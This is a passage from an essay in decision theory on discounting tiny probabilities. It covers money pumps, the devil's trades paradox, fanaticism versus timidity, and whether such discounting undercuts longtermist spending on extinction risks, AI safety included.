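Kosonen's own example is more disturbing. Suppose you have a 98% chance of winning $1. In the other 2% of cases, you choose between nothing and a coin flip that either wins $1 or loses $1 million. Anyone who reached that choice would take nothing. But at the start, planning to flip the coin gives a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. With a cutoff of 1.5%, a tail discounter ignores the loss and prefers that plan, and would even pay a small fee to avoid having the choice later. This is true however large the loss is, even if it is a trillion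 dollars or a city.

One possible defence is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the outset and sticking to it. In this case, that means accepting a 50% chance of losing $1 million for a 50% chance of winning $1. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this, and that seems right.

Barrett replies that fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps too. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game, and someone offers them a ticket for a second game that pays $1 more at every stage. The fanatic pays a little to switch. The second game then pays out, say, $9. Because the fanatic values an unplayed St Petersburg game above any finite sum, they would pay any amount to get the first ticket back. Barrett concludes that the fanatic's losses are worse because they have no limit.

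That comparison makes discounting look better than it is. A discounter can lose on two boxes containing ordinary sums of money, whereas a fanatic loses only if someone can offer unlimited prizes, which nobody can. Still, Barrett has shown that avoiding money pumps is no reason to become a fanatic, and he notes that theories with an upper limit on value or utility can avoid both kinds of loss.

### One certain death among a million people

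Lundgren and Stefánsson's case against de minimis rules is also a dilemma. If people apply a cutoff to risks one at a time, the rule can require them to ignore harms that nobody should ignore, including the certain death of a person. If they have to combine the risks first, they need more information and calculation than ordinary people can manage.

A machine that killed exactly one of a million people, chosen at random, would give each person a one-in-a-million risk of death, well below the cutoffs of Buffon and Condorcet. Someone who applied these cutoffs to each person separately would ignore every risk, even though one person was sure to die. Tail discounting avoids this mistake if it ranks outcomes by the number of deaths, because that number is always one.

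To use tail discounting, though, an assessor must know the whole range of outcomes and their probabilities before deciding which to leave out. Governments and engineers adopt cutoffs largely to avoid that work, so this is a strong practical objection. The most defensible versions of discounting can guide a choice once the analysis is complete, but they do little to justify dropping a hazard from a list at the beginning.

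Ignoring small probabilities can go wrong when each person's risk is considered separately, even if those risks are estimated accurately. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. Since everyone also enjoys a few seconds of excitement, the shot seems good for each individual. Someone who ignores small probabilities must therefore reject the attractive principle that an option is better if it gives each person better prospects.

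### The devil's 50,000 offers

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every rule for handling small probabilities has a serious drawback, so a different rule would not avoid all such problems.

In their story, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die shortly afterwards.

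Every theory has to respond in one of three ways:

- A reckless theory accepts all such trades, and so prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some vast benefit to a certain large one. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A timid theory refuses at some point to accept a slightly lower probability, however much larger the benefit.
- A non-transitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

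Tail discounting with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 is timid. Someone who used it would accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, even if the devil offered a trillion times as many years as usual. By then they would also have taken on a great deal of risk, having traded a certain year of life for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of living at all.

Barrett answers that the cutoff is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, lowering a probability slightly never seems to make it negligible, although 1 in 10²¹ clearly is. This explains why the whole series of trades looks mad even though each trade looks attractive. Barrett's answer is less helpful to a regulator, who has to write down a number, and it doesn't protect difference-making discounters. Each trade lowers their chance by too little to count, so they can go through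 the whole series and then pay to return to the first ticket.

The same three choices arise for harms. Under a reckless theory, 1,000 years of certain suffering is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period. Under a timid theory, it is better to risk a far larger harm if the probability of harm is very slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas find both views about as implausible as their counterparts for benefits.

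Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is right, so you weight each theory by how likely you think it is. Beckstead and Thomas argue that giving any weight to a reckless theory will then make your own choices reckless, because the enormous values it assigns outweigh everything else.

#### Events beyond anyone's influence

Timid theories have another cost, which is that events nobody can influence may affect which option is best. Barrett illustrates this with a choice between one life saved for certain and a 20% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose that some people on a distant planet will also survive, and that you can't affect how many. In five equally likely cases, the combined totals are:

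| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors on the planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| With the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| With the sure thing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In ascending order, the long shot's totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, and the sure thing's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The long shot is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given number of survivors. If you think this makes the long shot better, and that the distant planet should make no difference to your choice, you have to prefer the long shot even without the planet. The argument works for any probability, however small, if the table has enough cases, so it seems to show that everyone should be a fanatic.

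Jeffrey Russell found a flaw in this argument, which Barrett explains with two versions of the St Petersburg game. A spinner points left or right with equal probability. In the first game, left pays $2 and right pays $4, $8, $16 or more, depending on a series of coin flips. The second game uses the same spinner and flips but swaps left and right. Taken alone, each game offers the same chances of the same prizes, so they should be equally good. Suppose you already hold the first game and can add either another copy of it or the second game. Two copies of the first pay $4, $8, $16 and so on, with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. One of each pays $6, $10, $18 and so on, which is $2 more at each probability.

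The two principles behind the argument therefore contradict each other if prizes have no limit, whether or not you are a fanatic. Barrett would keep the idea that distant events don't matter and give up the other principle where they conflict. Under difference-making discounting, you then choose the sure thing in the table above, even though the long shot looks at least as good once you count everyone. He admits that some philosophers will find this unacceptable. They can use tail discounting instead, which never leads to that kind of choice but does let the distant planet affect the decision.

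Barrett successfully rebuts the claim that consistency forces people to be fanatics. He doesn't show, or claim to show, that any version of discounting is free of serious faults.

### Three arguments for ignoring extinction

Longtermism is the view that the effect on the far future matters most in our most important decisions. Its supporters often argue that even a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal, because so many people might live later. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not defeat this case for longtermism.

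Kosonen gives two answers to the argument that extinction is too unlikely to count. The first is that published estimates for the next hundred years are far above any reasonable cutoff. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and other permanent disasters, at 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI. Her second answer doesn't depend on such estimates. It concerns tail discounting, a rule that ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and extinction soon may be neither. The future has a real chance of being good, and also a real chance of containing so much suffering that extinction would have been less bad. If both chances exceed the cutoff, extinction falls between the ignored extremes, and tail discounting counts it even if its own probability is tiny.

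This second answer is correct about tail discounting, but it depends on a view about how bad the future might be. It also doesn't apply to difference-making discounting, which would ignore a tiny change in the chance of extinction.

Another argument is that the future is only large enough to outweigh present needs if people settle in space or create conscious computers, and that a discounter should ignore both possibilities. To test this, Kosonen compares ways to spend $10,000. Given to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, it saves about 2.5 lives. The table shows her estimates of what the same money achieves elsewhere, and how many future people there would have to be for it to do as much good:

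| Use of $10,000 | Cut in the risk over the next 100 years | Future lives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |

AI safety needs 25 billion future lives to pass the test, which would take only 182 years if 11 billion people live on Earth at a time, for 80 years each. Pandemic prevention would need about 900,000 years, and asteroid detection about 600 million. Kosonen concludes that AI safety passes even if humans never settle space.

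The arithmetic is right, but the figure for AI safety rests on untested assumptions. The assumptions are that the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the spending were a thousand times less effective, the number of lives needed would rise to 25 trillion, which would take about 180,000 years to reach.

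#### One person's share of a joint effort

The remaining argument is that, although extinction matters, one person's contribution is too small to count. All three reductions in the table are below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs for ignoring a probability, but only the reduction from asteroid detection is below Monton's much lower cutoff.

Kosonen replies that reasoning this way can lead a group to disaster. She imagines an asteroid on course for Earth and many separate defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. With Buffon's cutoff, every operator can ignore the chance that their own shot will work, and if they all decide that firing isn't worth the effort, the asteroid hits Earth. If they all fire, the chance that at least one shot succeeds is 99.3%. Kosonen proposes that people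 should consider whether the group has a real chance of making a difference, and do their part if it does.

The same reasoning would treat a $10,000 donation to AI safety as part of a larger sum. By Kosonen's figures, 100,000 such donations would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's cutoff but below Buffon's, so someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's cutoff would need a group ten times as large. The answer depends on who belongs to the group, and a donor could define it narrowly to avoid giving or broadly to justify almost anything.

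Kosonen acknowledges another drawback: what you should do now depends on the choices other people face, even if they are far away and you can't influence them. On this view, the operator of the only defence system on Earth should ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving everyone. But one operator among 100,000 should fire, even though that shot has only about a 1 in 3 million chance of saving anyone, because it matters only if all the others miss.
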